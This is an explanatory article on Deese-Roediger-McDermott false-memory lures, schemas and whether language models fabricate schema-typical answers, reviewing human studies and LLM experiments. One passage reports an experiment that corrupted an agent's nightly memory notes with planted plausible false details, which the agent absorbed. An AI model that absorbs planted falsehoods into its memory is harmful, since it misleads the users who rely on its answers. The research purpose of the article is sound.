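# Schema-congruent lures as a test of where language models fabricate

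## What is a schema-congruent lure, and what could it show about a language model?

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) test is a psychological experiment that uses lists of words to produce false memories. One list has 15 words related to "sleep", including bed, rest, tired, dream, blanket, snore, pillow and yawn, but not "sleep" itself. People who have just heard the list often recall "sleep", and on a later test they accept it as a word they heard about as often as they accept words that were on the list.

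Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure. A lure is a false answer or absent item that an experimenter offers, or leaves available, to see whether someone accepts or produces it. A schema-congruent lure fits general expectations about its set or situation better than other false answers do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also state falsehoods confidently. If models tend to give the false answer that best fits the pattern, as people do when they misremember, researchers could use well-chosen lures to predict where a model is likely to go wrong.

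### The DRM test

The psychologist James Deese published the original experiment in 1959, using 36 lists of 12 words, but few people noticed it. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) counted 14 citations since 1969 and revived the procedure in two experiments of their own.

In the study phase of the first experiment, 36 students at Rice University listened to six lists of words, at about one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, they took a recall test, with two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered. They were told not to guess, so a student who wrote "sleep" was claiming that the word had been on the list. After recalling the sixth list, they took a recognition test, in which they rated each of 42 words from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it was old, meaning that it had been on a list).

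Twelve of the 42 words were studied words and six were critical lures, one for each list. The experimenters took another twelve, which were weakly related to the lists, from further down the same tables of word associations. For the list around "chair" they chose "couch" and "floor". The last twelve had no particular relation to any list.

The test includes weakly related and unrelated words because a false-alarm rate, the share of absent items that a person accepts as present, is not enough to show a false memory. Someone who marks everything "old" accepts every critical lure without having a false memory of "sleep" in particular, but they also accept the unrelated words, which reveals the habit. Roediger and McDermott cite a 1979 experiment by L. M. Paul in which people falsely accepted 20% of the synonyms of studied words and 17% of unrelated words, so only three percentage points can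 be attributed to meaning.

Weakly related words also help test whether people accept a lure only because they remember the list's topic. A person who remembers only that the list was about furniture should accept "couch" as readily as "chair". If people accept "chair" much more often, remembering the topic cannot fully explain the difference.

People might also accept critical lures such as "sleep" and "chair" because they are common words, whatever lists they have studied. To check this, the second experiment withheld eight of its 24 lists of 15 words from students but included their critical lures on the test. Students accepted 16% of those lures, compared with 11% of ordinary words from the same lists. The difference is small, but it appeared even though students had not heard these lists. A test of language models has to allow for a similar bias, since some answers are common whatever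 the question.

A false memory can form without a leading question. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, distinguish errors of omission, or forgetting something that was present, from errors of commission, or remembering something that was absent. Their example is a shopper who forgets a list of fruit to buy, comes home with oranges, and wrongly remembers oranges on the list, though nobody had suggested them.

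### Schemas

The oranges come from the shopper's knowledge of what lists of fruit usually contain. This knowledge is an example of a schema, which is general knowledge of what a kind of thing is usually like. People use schemas to fill in what they did not see or did not retain. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) traces most modern versions of the idea to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in *Remembering* (1932) called a schema "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences".

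Bartlett's best-known study used a Native American folktale, *The War of the Ghosts*. *Breaking from the Past* (Hirst, 2022) recounts how Bartlett had Cambridge students read the story, then stopped them on the college quad days or years later to ask what they remembered. They had forgotten a good deal and added some details of their own. Many set the tale on an island, which the original never mentions. Near the end, "something black" comes out of one character, and students often changed this to foaming at the mouth or vomiting, which makes more sense to a Western reader.

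Bartlett's method was loose, and in 1995 Roediger and McDermott wrote that nobody had yet replicated his result under instructions that stressed accurate remembering. Bergman and Roediger did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), and found the same rationalising and a larger share of distorted material at longer delays.

But schemas cannot account for everything people remember. Brewer and Nakamura discuss people who visit an office and later recall books or filing cabinets that were not in it. A schema explains these false memories, but not how anyone could remember that the typewriter was an Underwood or that one chair was plastic. They conclude that recall combines specific traces with general knowledge, and on that account the schema influences recall most where the traces are sparse. "Books" is then a good lure for someone who has seen an office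 without any, and "anvil" is a poor one.

It is debatable whether the SLEEP list works through a schema in quite this sense. Roediger and McDermott suggest that it may, with "sleep" as the prototype around which the list was built, but they also give another explanation, in which each word activates its associates.

### Language models and fabrication

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "The engraver was born in", the probability may be spread over dozens of towns, yet the program can still name one with no more hedging than it used for "Paris".

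The model gets these probabilities from training. Developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust billions of numerical weights until its predictions come close to what the text contains, then train it further to act as an assistant. The finished model has no file of the original text to consult. Hirst considers such neural networks a good model of Bartlett's schemas, because a new experience changes weights across the network instead of leaving a separate record. This similarity in storage does not settle whether people and language models make similar errors.

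Besides what it learned in training, a model can draw on the prompt, which includes the question, the earlier conversation, and any documents a user has pasted in or a search has fetched. In closed-book questioning, the experimenter supplies no documents and allows no search, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses closed-book questioning, with external tools switched off.

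A fabrication is a specific false claim that a model states as fact. "I don't know" is not a fabrication, and neither is a wrong guess that the model labels as a guess. Researchers usually say "hallucination", but they use the word for so many things that hallucination has become hard to measure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, prefer terms from psychology, such as the availability heuristic, which in a model means relying on whatever the training data repeat most often.

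In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use "factual fabrication" more narrowly, for claims that nobody can verify, such as a statement that someone named Sarah Collins reached Mars in 2022. They class "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" as a "factual contradiction". Under the broader definition, both are fabrications.

A model can fabricate because it lacks a fact, or because it gives another answer despite having the fact. Kim and colleagues illustrate the second case with the Moses illusion, in which people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. To tell the two cases apart in a model, they reword the question and vary the instructions and settings without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible.

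### Two ways of giving the test to a model

The direct way is to put the studied list in the prompt. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models 12 lists and had them classify test words as on the list or not. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using 12 of the Roediger-McDermott lists.

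This keeps the original design nearly intact, including all four kinds of test word, but the list stays in the model's context. A student hears each word once and then has to rely on memory. De Langis and colleagues found that even their smaller models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Forgetting, which lets the schema influence people's answers, therefore plays little part. A false alarm would show association overriding text the model could still read, but a score with no false alarms wouldn't show what the same model does when it has no text to consult.

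Familiarity with the test could also affect the results. One of Roediger and McDermott's students noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and she was the only student who never recalled a critical lure. The lists have been in print since 1995, so a model's training data may well include them, along with an explanation of how they work.

The other way to adapt the test is to treat the training text as the list and ask the model closed-book questions. An open question ("What is the capital of Turkey?") corresponds to recall, and a yes-or-no question ("Is Istanbul the capital of Turkey?") to recognition. In many countries the capital is also the largest city, and a model that has absorbed this pattern has something like a schema for capitals, which for Turkey suggests Istanbul.

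For the question "What is the capital of Turkey?", Istanbul is the typical answer, meaning the answer that general patterns favour, whether or not it is true. Because the true answer is Ankara, the question is a conflict item. Good models answer this correctly, so a real test needs less familiar facts. A typical answer also need not be famous. "Ivan" is a typical first name for an obscure Russian merchant of the 1850s, even though it doesn't refer to anyone well known.

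This version is closer to how people use the models, but it gives the experimenter much less control. Roediger and McDermott knew that "sleep" was not on the tape. Hardly anyone outside the company that trained a model can search all of its training data, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training corpora inevitably contain errors and half-truths. A model that names Istanbul might be filling a gap or repeating somebody's mistake. The unrelated words also need a replacement, and the closest equivalent is a matched control, an item of similar fame, length and difficulty that lacks the tempting association.

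### Where the fabrications might fall

Suppose a model has no stored birthplace for a minor Portuguese engraver but names one anyway. There are at least three hypotheses about which place it will name.

The first possibility is that fabrications cluster on the typical answer. The model answers "Lisbon" for one engraver and again for the next. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* defends a similar view, that a model errs when a frequent association outweighs the answer that the question's details support. If so, an experimenter can specify the likely wrong answer beforehand, and conflict items will produce more errors than matched controls.

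The second hypothesis is that fabrications are only of the right type. The model names some Portuguese town, and Lisbon comes up no more often than its fame alone would explain. Alansari and Luqman's Saudi example fits this hypothesis, though it is a textbook illustration and so carries no weight as evidence. Riyadh is the largest city as well as the capital, so the schema would have given the right answer, and the wrong answer was another Saudi city. People invent answers like this too. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), non-experts answered technical questions from memory. One answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works used vocabulary from a neighbouring part of biology but got the mechanism wrong, describing the correction of misfolded proteins.

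The third hypothesis is that wrong answers scatter. The model might say Braga on one try and Faro on the next, so that one wrong answer doesn't help predict another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for one person's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Three attempts are too few to settle much. A model that favoured a single date a fifth of the time, and otherwise chose at random, would still give three different dates in about nine out of ten sets of three attempts. There is also hardly any schema for a person's birthday, so wrong answers could scatter there and still gather on other kinds of question. Each of the three hypotheses could be true for a different kind of question.

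The difference matters to anyone who has to decide which outputs to check. Scattered fabrications are easy to catch by asking several times and distrusting answers that change. If fabrications cluster around the same answer, this procedure can return the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Similarly, Alansari and Luqman note that checks based on the model's own confidence often miss errors made with high confidence. If fabrications are only of the right type, the checker has to look up names, dates and places whether or not they look ordinary.

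If fabrications clustered on the typical answer, they would be easier to predict but harder to notice. Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" for 100 engravers whose birthplaces it does not know, and 40 of them were born there. The 60 fabrications look the same as the 40 correct answers. Kim and colleagues stress that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. A reader who judges by plausibility will therefore accept all 100 answers. The details in the question are a better clue. If they place an engraver's family, training and early work in Porto, the answer "Lisbon" is worth checking before the others.

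## What decides how often people accept the missing item?

Deese built every list from the words that people most often associate with a missing word, but some lists led people to write down the missing word more often than others. After the list for "needle" (thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp, point, pricked, thimble, haystack, pain, hurt, injection), 42% of people wrote down "needle", while nobody wrote down "butterfly" after the list for that word.

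To find out why, Deese gave the list words one at a time to a different group and asked for the first word that came to mind. People often answer "thread" with "needle", but hardly anyone answers "wing" or "insect" with "butterfly". The more often a list's words prompted the missing word in this second group, the more often the first group had falsely recalled it. The correlation was 0.87, out of a maximum of 1.

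### The size of the effect

Roediger and McDermott began with six lists, nearly all of them among Deese's most effective. Students wrote down 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down 40% of the critical lures, about the same rate as for words from the middle of a list. Other wrong words turned up on only 14% of the lists, so the students weren't guessing freely. When students wrote the lure, it fell in the last fifth of their answers 63% of the time and in the first fifth 2% of the time.

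The recognition test gave these results:

| Test word | Accepted as old | "Sure" it was old |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 86% | 75% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related | 21% | almost none |
| Unrelated | 2% | almost none |

The gap between 21% and 84% is too wide to explain easily by memory of the topic alone. The students were certain about the lures less often than about the words they had heard, but still more than half the time.

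In the second experiment, which used longer lists, false recall rose to 55%, while correct recall of words from the middle of the lists was 47%. Students recalled half of the lists and did arithmetic after the others. On the later recognition test, they accepted 81% of the lures from the recalled lists and 72% from the rest, so recalling a list strengthens the false memory but isn't needed to produce it.

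For each word they accepted, the students also reported whether they remembered hearing it (recalling the speaker's voice, perhaps, or the word before it) or just knew it had been on the tape. For lists they had recalled, they said they remembered hearing 72% of the lures they accepted, the same share as for accepted words that had been on the tape.

### Strong lists and weak lists

Averages over well-chosen lists hide how much the lists differ. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (1999), measured false recall for 36 lists. People falsely recalled "window" 65% of the time and "sleep" 61%, but "foot" only 35%, "fruit" 20% and "king" 10%. Even lists on the same subject can differ widely. The list for "sweet" produced its lure 54% of the time, while a later list for "bitter", which shares the words "sour", "taste" and "chocolate", did so 1% of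 the time.

These rates depend on the procedure as well as the list. Mak (2024), in *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory"*, took the 20 strongest lists but showed only the first eight words of each. The 488 participants saw all 160 words before trying to recall any of them, some shortly afterwards and some 12 hours later. They falsely recalled 12.9% of the lures. The procedure changed in too many ways to tell which change lowered the rate, but a lure that 61% of people falsely remember in one experiment can't be expected to produce the same rate in another.

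The number of related words probably matters. Roediger and McDermott cite a 1988 experiment by Douglas Hintzman that varied how many members of a category people studied. People falsely accepted a new member about 8% of the time when they had studied none from its category, and about 35% when they had studied five.

### Backward and forward associative strength

Deese's measure is now known as backward associative strength. For each word on the list, researchers find the share of people who give the critical lure as their first association, then average these shares over the list:

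backward strength = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the share for the first word and n is the number of words. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, print the values for a list whose critical lure is "shirt":

| Word | Share answering "shirt" | Word | Share answering "shirt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blouse | 0.647 | polo | 0.177 |
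| sleeves | 0.347 | jersey | 0.174 |
| collar | 0.342 | vest | 0.143 |
| shorts | 0.252 | cuffs | 0.143 |
| button | 0.240 | tie | 0.074 |
| pants | 0.185 | pocket | 0.058 |

The 12 values add up to 2.782, for a mean of 0.232, so on average about 23% of people say "shirt" in response to a word from this list. The values are uneven, though, and "blouse" alone accounts for almost a quarter of the total.

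Forward associative strength measures the opposite direction, or how often the lure makes people think of the words on the list. For this list, that is how often "shirt" makes people say "blouse" or "collar". The two directions can be very different. "Excedrin", an American brand of painkiller, readily makes people think of headaches and aspirin, but almost nobody hears "headache" and says "Excedrin".

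Experimenters usually build lists from forward associations, starting with the missing word and collecting the words it brings to mind. Most lists therefore have similar forward strength, which makes its effect hard to detect. Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, avoided this problem by using 28 six-word lists, each with three critical lures. They varied forward strength widely while keeping average backward strength about the same.

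The experiment's 40 students accepted 20% of the lures from lists with strong forward associations and 19% from lists with weak ones, compared with about 6% of unrelated words. Across the 84 lures, the correlation between forward strength and false recognition was only 0.05. Backward strength had a strong, statistically significant relationship with false recognition. The experiment could have missed a small effect of forward strength, and some earlier studies reported one.

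The result is easier to see within a single list. Students who studied "abnormal, average, same, regular, usual, boring" accepted "normal" 60% of the time, "routine" 5% of the time and "norm" never. All three words suit the list, but their backward strengths differ. Beato and Arndt, who add these strengths up over the six words instead of averaging them, report 0.723 for "normal", 0.034 for "routine" and 0.020 for "norm". Nobody accepted "Excedrin", although it had the highest forward strength of all 84 lures.

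In one exception, students who saw "sad, end, funeral, bury, heaven, grave" accepted "death" 40% of the time and "die" 30%, although the backward strength of "death" was more than ten times that of "die". Only about 20 students saw each list, so the rates for single lures are rough, but the result for "die" suggests that people can accept a word because it fits the meaning of a list, even if the list's words seldom call it to mind.

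Most of this evidence is correlational, but Knott, Dewhurst and Howe (2011) manipulated backward strength in both DRM lists and lists of category members. They found more false memories when it was high, in both recall and recognition.

### Activation or gist?

Psychologists have two main explanations for these results. In the activation-monitoring account, each word is linked to its associates in a network. Hearing "bed" activates "bed" and, more weakly, "sleep". "Rest", "tired" and "dream" add to the activation of "sleep", until it is as active as a word on the list. During the test, the person has to work out whether this activation came from hearing "sleep" or only thinking of it. If they can't tell, they report "sleep". On this account, backward strength matters because it measures how much activation reaches the lure, and forward strength should matter little.

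It isn't clear whether people have to think of the lure consciously. The students' claims to remember hearing it suggest that it may have crossed their minds while they listened. But *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* reports false recognition even when each list word appeared for only 20 milliseconds, which leaves little time for deliberate thought.

The other explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store both the particular words, as verbatim traces, and their combined meaning, as gist traces. "Sleep" matches the gist of its list, so someone who relies on gist will accept it. Gist also fades more slowly than verbatim detail.

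This theory also applies to sentences. Roediger and McDermott describe a 1971 experiment by Bransford and Franks, in which people read separately that a rock had rolled down a mountain and crushed a hut, and that the hut was tiny. Because they remembered the scene but not the wording, they were later confident they had seen a sentence about the rock crushing "the tiny hut" that was never shown to them.

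Under both theories, people who remember the studied words better should accept fewer critical lures. Huff and colleagues had some students unscramble each word as they studied it ("terhad" for "thread"), while others read the words aloud. Across two experiments, the students who unscrambled the words accepted 85% of studied words and 48% of critical lures, compared with 80% and 62% for those who read them aloud. Statistical estimates suggested that the students who unscrambled the words had stored less information pointing towards the lure and had judged the test words more strictly. The result therefore doesn't favour either theory.

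The two explanations are hard to separate because words that call up the same lure usually have related meanings too. To measure gist on its own, Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025), in *How gist and association affect false memory*, asked 150 students to rate from 1 to 7 how closely the 15 words of each list were related in meaning. The "sweet" list scored 5.55 and the "bitter" list 3.75. Across 55 lists, the ratings correlated at 0.49 with backward strength, so the two measures overlap only partly.

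Chang and colleagues then gave 530 other students a recognition test without recall beforehand. Taken separately, gist and backward strength predicted false recognition about equally well, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. When they put both into one statistical model along with other properties of the lists, only gist remained a reliable predictor. In older data on immediate recall, backward strength was the reliable predictor and gist added almost nothing.

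That is a real difference, though it depends on statistically separating two overlapping measures across only 55 lists. The tests may also contribute to it. Backward strength is measured by having people produce a word, which recall also requires, and Chang and colleagues allow that this similarity could help backward strength predict recall. If the difference is general, a yes-or-no question and an open question about the same fact could mislead people for partly different reasons.

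Backward strength also mattered less as the gist of a list grew stronger. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that people who notice an obvious theme, as in a list of military words, pay less attention to what each word brings to mind, but their study did not test this.

A computer can recover part of the gist ratings from text alone. Word2vec, a program that predates today's chatbots, represents each word as a vector, a long series of numbers based on how people use the word in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Chang and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of words in each list and found that this average had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' ratings. Patterns of word use therefore capture a good deal of what makes a list seem coherent to people, which in turn helps predict which lures they will accept.

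### Errors from general knowledge

In a DRM experiment, people falsely remember the lure mostly because of a list they have just heard. Other false memories draw on what people knew before the experiment. Macmillan's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office*, a textbook illustration, summarises the best-known example, the office study by Brewer and Treyens (1981). Participants waited briefly in a professor's office, then went to another room, where the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall what was in the office. Besides the books and filing cabinets, many falsely remembered a telephone, a lamp, pens, pencils or a coffee cup.

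The participants gave these answers without a list of associates to prompt them, although the real furniture may have had some of the same effect. Still, they were trying to remember a particular room they had seen a little earlier, and the researchers knew exactly what was in it.

A test of people's memory for US presidents removes even this study phase. In *Recognizing the Presidents* (2016), Roediger and Andrew DeSoto showed 326 people full names online and asked which had been presidents. According to Newser's *Name That President?* (2016), 41 of the names belonged to presidents and 82 did not. The other names included figures from American history and ordinary names that belonged to nobody especially famous. Participants rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100.

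Participants recognised 88% of the real presidents, although Americans in earlier studies could recall only about half. Washington University in St. Louis' *Americans recognize 'past presidents' who never were, study finds* reports that about 71% also accepted Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, who was never president. Their average certainty about Hamilton was 83. Less than 60% recognised Franklin Pierce, and the same was true of Chester Arthur, though both were presidents. Moore (2016), in *Name that president?*, notes that the survey took place two months before the musical about Hamilton opened on Broadway, so its Broadway run can't explain why people accepted him.

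This is the closest human counterpart to asking a language model a closed-book question. The researchers gave people nothing to memorize, so people had to answer from what they had learned over the years from school, books and banknotes. As with a model's training data, nobody could check everything each person had read or heard, but the researchers could still identify false answers because the list of presidents is public.

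The experiment also shows why fame alone is a poor predictor of which wrong names people will accept. Roediger says nobody would take Elvis Presley for a past president, because a name has to be familiar "in the right context". People associate Hamilton, like several early presidents, with the founding of the United States.

Nearly a third of participants also accepted "Thomas Moore", which the researchers had included as a common name. They suspect that it sounded right for a president, or that people confused it with Sir Thomas More, the adviser to Henry VIII. Some people may accept almost any name that sounds presidential, so without such names for comparison, we might attribute too much of Hamilton's 71% acceptance rate to his place in American history.

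Roediger had expected participants to falsely recognize Benjamin Franklin most often. More than a quarter accepted Franklin's name, but far fewer than accepted Hamilton's, even though Franklin is at least as famous, belongs to the same period and also appears on a banknote. Roediger's general explanation is that familiarity misleads people when they can't recall what a person did. This could explain the difference if more people know Franklin as a diplomat and scientist than know Hamilton as Treasury secretary, but the published results don't include a test of what participants knew about either man.

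## Do language models falsely recognise words from a list they have just read?

Language models usually don't falsely recognise words from a list they have just read. While the list is still in the prompt, most models correctly deny that the lure "sleep" was on it, and several have never made the mistake. Errors become common mainly when the prompt contains hundreds of overlapping facts, or when an experimenter removes the model's record of the exact words.

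### Small models and single lists

De Langis and colleagues tested six open models (models whose weights anyone can download) on their 12 lists, with 168 questions in all. Gemma 9B, a small model from Google, correctly rejected 79.8% of the critical lures and all of the unrelated words, so a general habit of answering "yes" can't explain its errors on the lures. With only 12 lists, though, a few strong ones could account for most of the errors.

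Qwen2 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, also accepted lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often. Its errors therefore look like a general tendency to answer "yes" and are not evidence of a lure effect.

The three larger models were nearly perfect. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that models exceed normal human scores in most cases but may have difficulty inhibiting automatic responses. Answering "yes" to "sleep" could be such a response, but the larger models hardly ever gave it.

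Small models don't always show false recognition either. For *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues put each of Roediger and McDermott's 24 lists in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, a successor to Qwen2 7B, and asked whether the critical lure had been on the list. They repeated the test five times, and the model never accepted a lure.

### What is behind GPT-4.1's 11.4%?

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a longer task. The model read eight lists of 15 words, then labelled 48 test words as old or new. It labelled every studied word as old, along with 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the unstudied words.

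In one condition, the model did arithmetic between the lists and the test, as people often do in these experiments. It still recognised every studied word, which is unsurprising because the lists were still in the prompt. However, in *Memory GAPS* (2024), Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, made no errors in immediate recognition, but on a delayed test it recognised fewer studied words and accepted more absent ones than people did.

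GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the critical lures, an average of 0.9 per test, since each test contained eight, one for each studied list. It would get the same score by accepting one particular lure in about nine tests out of ten and never accepting the other seven. Cao and colleagues don't report how many times they ran the test, so there is no way to tell whether the tendency extends beyond one or two lists.

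The comparison with unstudied words is also weaker than it could be. The test included the critical lures of four lists that the model had not read, which would show how often it accepts such words anyway, but Cao and colleagues don't report the results for these lures separately. The test didn't include any weakly related words either, so even a large gap could have come from remembering the topics of the lists.

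The same study tested two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and both rejected every lure. Each ran only once per condition, and eight lures are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A model with a 31% chance of accepting each lure, independently of the others, would still reject all eight about one time in 20.

Only one of the three language models Cao and colleagues tested accepted any lures, and it accepted them six percentage points more often than other unstudied words. The gap was 82 points for Roediger and McDermott's students. These results don't justify Cao and colleagues' conclusion that language models, like people, are "susceptible" to falsely remembering related words.

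### A newer model and new lists

By late 2026, the classic lists had become a poor test for leading models. When Zou (2026) tried them on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Can an LLM dream?*, the model named the missing words. A model that recognises the experiment can avoid the error for that reason alone. Zou therefore built new lists from published word-association data and presented them in ordinary conversation without announcing a test.

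Zou also tested the model without the original list. The model ran as an agent with written notes of limited total length, which it updated each night after reading the day's conversation. The next day it had only the notes. It took the DRM test on the evening it read the lists and again after that night's update. In 30 runs, it never identified the missing word as having been on the list.

Zou's explanation is that the agent can't read back a word it never wrote down. Notes in words preserve the difference between "bed" and "sleep" even when they leave a lot out. In two runs, Zou's alterations to the conversation had changed the message containing another list, which the agent was supposed to recall in order. The agent said it had no record of the list and did not make one up.

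The agent's memory was much easier to corrupt with false details supplied by someone else. Before some of the nightly rewrites, Zou changed details in 40% of the messages to plausible wrong ones, such as "cherries" for "peaches" in a question about which US state produces the most. For some questions, this altered one message containing the answer but left another intact. The agent answered 40% of those questions correctly, compared with 75% without any alterations. When Zou used passages from *Moby-Dick* instead, the agent left them out of its notes and still answered 79% of such questions correctly.

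Plausibility mattered here, as it does for a schema-congruent lure, but the agent read the wrong details in the conversation and accepted them rather than producing them itself. This resembles what psychologists call the misinformation effect, in which people hear a false detail after an event and later include it in their account.

### When the same names keep recurring

GPT-4.1 made many more errors in another of Cao and colleagues' experiments, on the fan effect. An item's fan is the number of studied facts it appears in. If someone learns that the lawyer is in the park and that the lawyer is in the church, "lawyer" has a fan of two. As fan increases, people take longer to recognise the facts and often make more mistakes.

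The first version used 32 sentences that each put a person in a place. The model then had to distinguish these sentences from new pairings of the same people and places. Its accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place appeared in one sentence, and 91.5% when each appeared in two.

The second version replaced the people and places with invented names for objects and locations, so that general knowledge could not help or mislead the model. The model read 980 pairs, with fans ranging from 1 to 20. It then judged those pairs and 980 new pairs made by recombining their halves. Five runs with fresh names gave 9,800 judgements.

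As fan rose from 1 to 20, the model's acceptance of studied pairs stayed almost level, going from 97.0% to 98.8%. Its false-alarm rate for recombined pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. Cao and colleagues also measured how strongly the model favoured each answer, using the probabilities it gave to "old" and "new":

evidence = log [P(old) / P(new)]

A positive value favours "old", a negative value favours "new", and zero means they are equally likely. For recombined pairs, the average rose from −4.7, or odds of roughly 100 to 1 against "old", to about zero. For studied pairs, it rose from 6.6 to 8.3. The model still recognised the studied pairs, but the recombined pairs had come to look familiar too, apparently because their halves had appeared so often.

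The highest figure, 52.5%, is unreliable. Each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, which can form only 400 pairs, and at a fan of 20 the model studied all 400. No unstudied pairs were left to use as false ones, so it is unclear what the recombined pairs at this level were. If some of them had been on the list, "old" was the correct answer for those pairs. The trend doesn't depend entirely on this level, because the rise began at a fan of 3, where 340 of the 400 possible pairs were still unstudied.

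The length of the test probably also raised the false-alarm rate at every fan level. The model answered all the questions in one continuous conversation, which by the end held nearly 3,000 pairs. Its false-alarm rate was 12.7% over the first 280 questions and 64.9% over the last 280. Length can't explain the differences between fan levels, because the experimenters shuffled the levels together. In Zou's test, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 96–100% of the fan questions correctly, though that test paired each person with only one or a few places.

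The fan experiment shows that a model can misremember a prompt, but not that a schema causes the error, since nobody has general expectations about invented names. The recombined pairs fitted what the model had just read, while "sleep" also fits what people knew before they heard the list.

### Recognition by similarity alone

A system that stores words only by their meaning easily makes the DRM error. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model to store each word from 24 DRM lists as a vector of 1,024 numbers. They treated a test word as recognised if its vector was similar enough to those of the list. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

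With a threshold of 0.82, the system accepted 14 of the 24 critical lures, or 58.3%, and none of the unrelated words. Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55% and stress that they did not tune the system to match it.

They set the threshold at 0.82 because it kept out every unrelated word, and they call it "an operating convention". But any higher threshold would also keep those words out, and would let in fewer lures. "Sleep" passed with a score of 0.821, while "rough" failed with 0.819. On the four lists for which the study gives scores, the studied words score 1.000 and no lure scores above 0.835, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept every studied word and reject every lure.

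The match with people also depends on the embedding model. *The Price of Meaning*, from the same group, reports that a smaller model accepted only 5 of the 24 lures. Lures are similar to their lists, but the agreement between 58.3% and 55% is weak evidence about human memory.

*The Price of Meaning* also argues that changing the threshold can't always solve the problem. Suppose the system scores every word x against the same query vector w, such as the average of the list, and accepts x if the score w·x is above a threshold τ. Suppose too that every studied word clears the threshold by at least m, and that the lure's vector c is close to a weighted average of the studied words' vectors:

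c = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + e

The weights a₁ to aₙ are positive or zero and add up to 1, and e is a small leftover of length δ. If w has length 1, then

w·c = a₁(w·x₁) + … + aₙ(w·xₙ) + w·e ≥ τ + m − δ

If every studied word scores at least τ + m, their average does too. The leftover can lower the lure's score below that average by at most δ, so the lure also passes the threshold if δ is smaller than m. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the lure would also exclude at least one studied word, unless the lure scores lower than all of them.

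The proof is sound, but its application to the DRM lists is less clear. Barman and colleagues report that δ was smaller than m for all 24 lures. The inequality implies that all 24 should have passed, but only 14 did at the threshold they used. The two measurements must have used different thresholds or different scoring methods.

The argument applies only to systems that judge by similarity. A language model with the list in its prompt can check for the word itself, which is how Barman and colleagues explain why Qwen2.5-7B accepted no lures. Keyword search also accepted none, but it is much less useful for finding related material. Its results agreed with those of a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries.

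### Taking away the exact words

If that explanation is right, a model that can no longer look up the words should start accepting lures. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, using models with two kinds of memory for the prompt. Attention, which most language models rely on, keeps a separate record for each token, and the model can search these records when it needs a particular word. The other kind, a recurrent state, is a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads.

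The experimenters had each model read a list of 8 to 10 associates, then deleted one of the two memories before asking whether the exact word "sleep" had been on it. For comparison, they asked about absent words unrelated to the list and about words that were on it. These are the acceptance rates with both memories intact and with only the summary left:

| Model | Lures, intact | Lures, summary only | Unrelated, summary only | Studied, summary only |
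|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 72% | 0% | 100% |

Given only the summary, the two smaller Qwen models responded much like Roediger and McDermott's students, accepting nearly as many lures as studied words but few unrelated words. But they could not retrieve anything specific. When the experimenters asked for the item at a given position in a list, Qwen3.5-4B got every answer wrong. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, the summary preserved the gist of the list but lost the verbatim traces.

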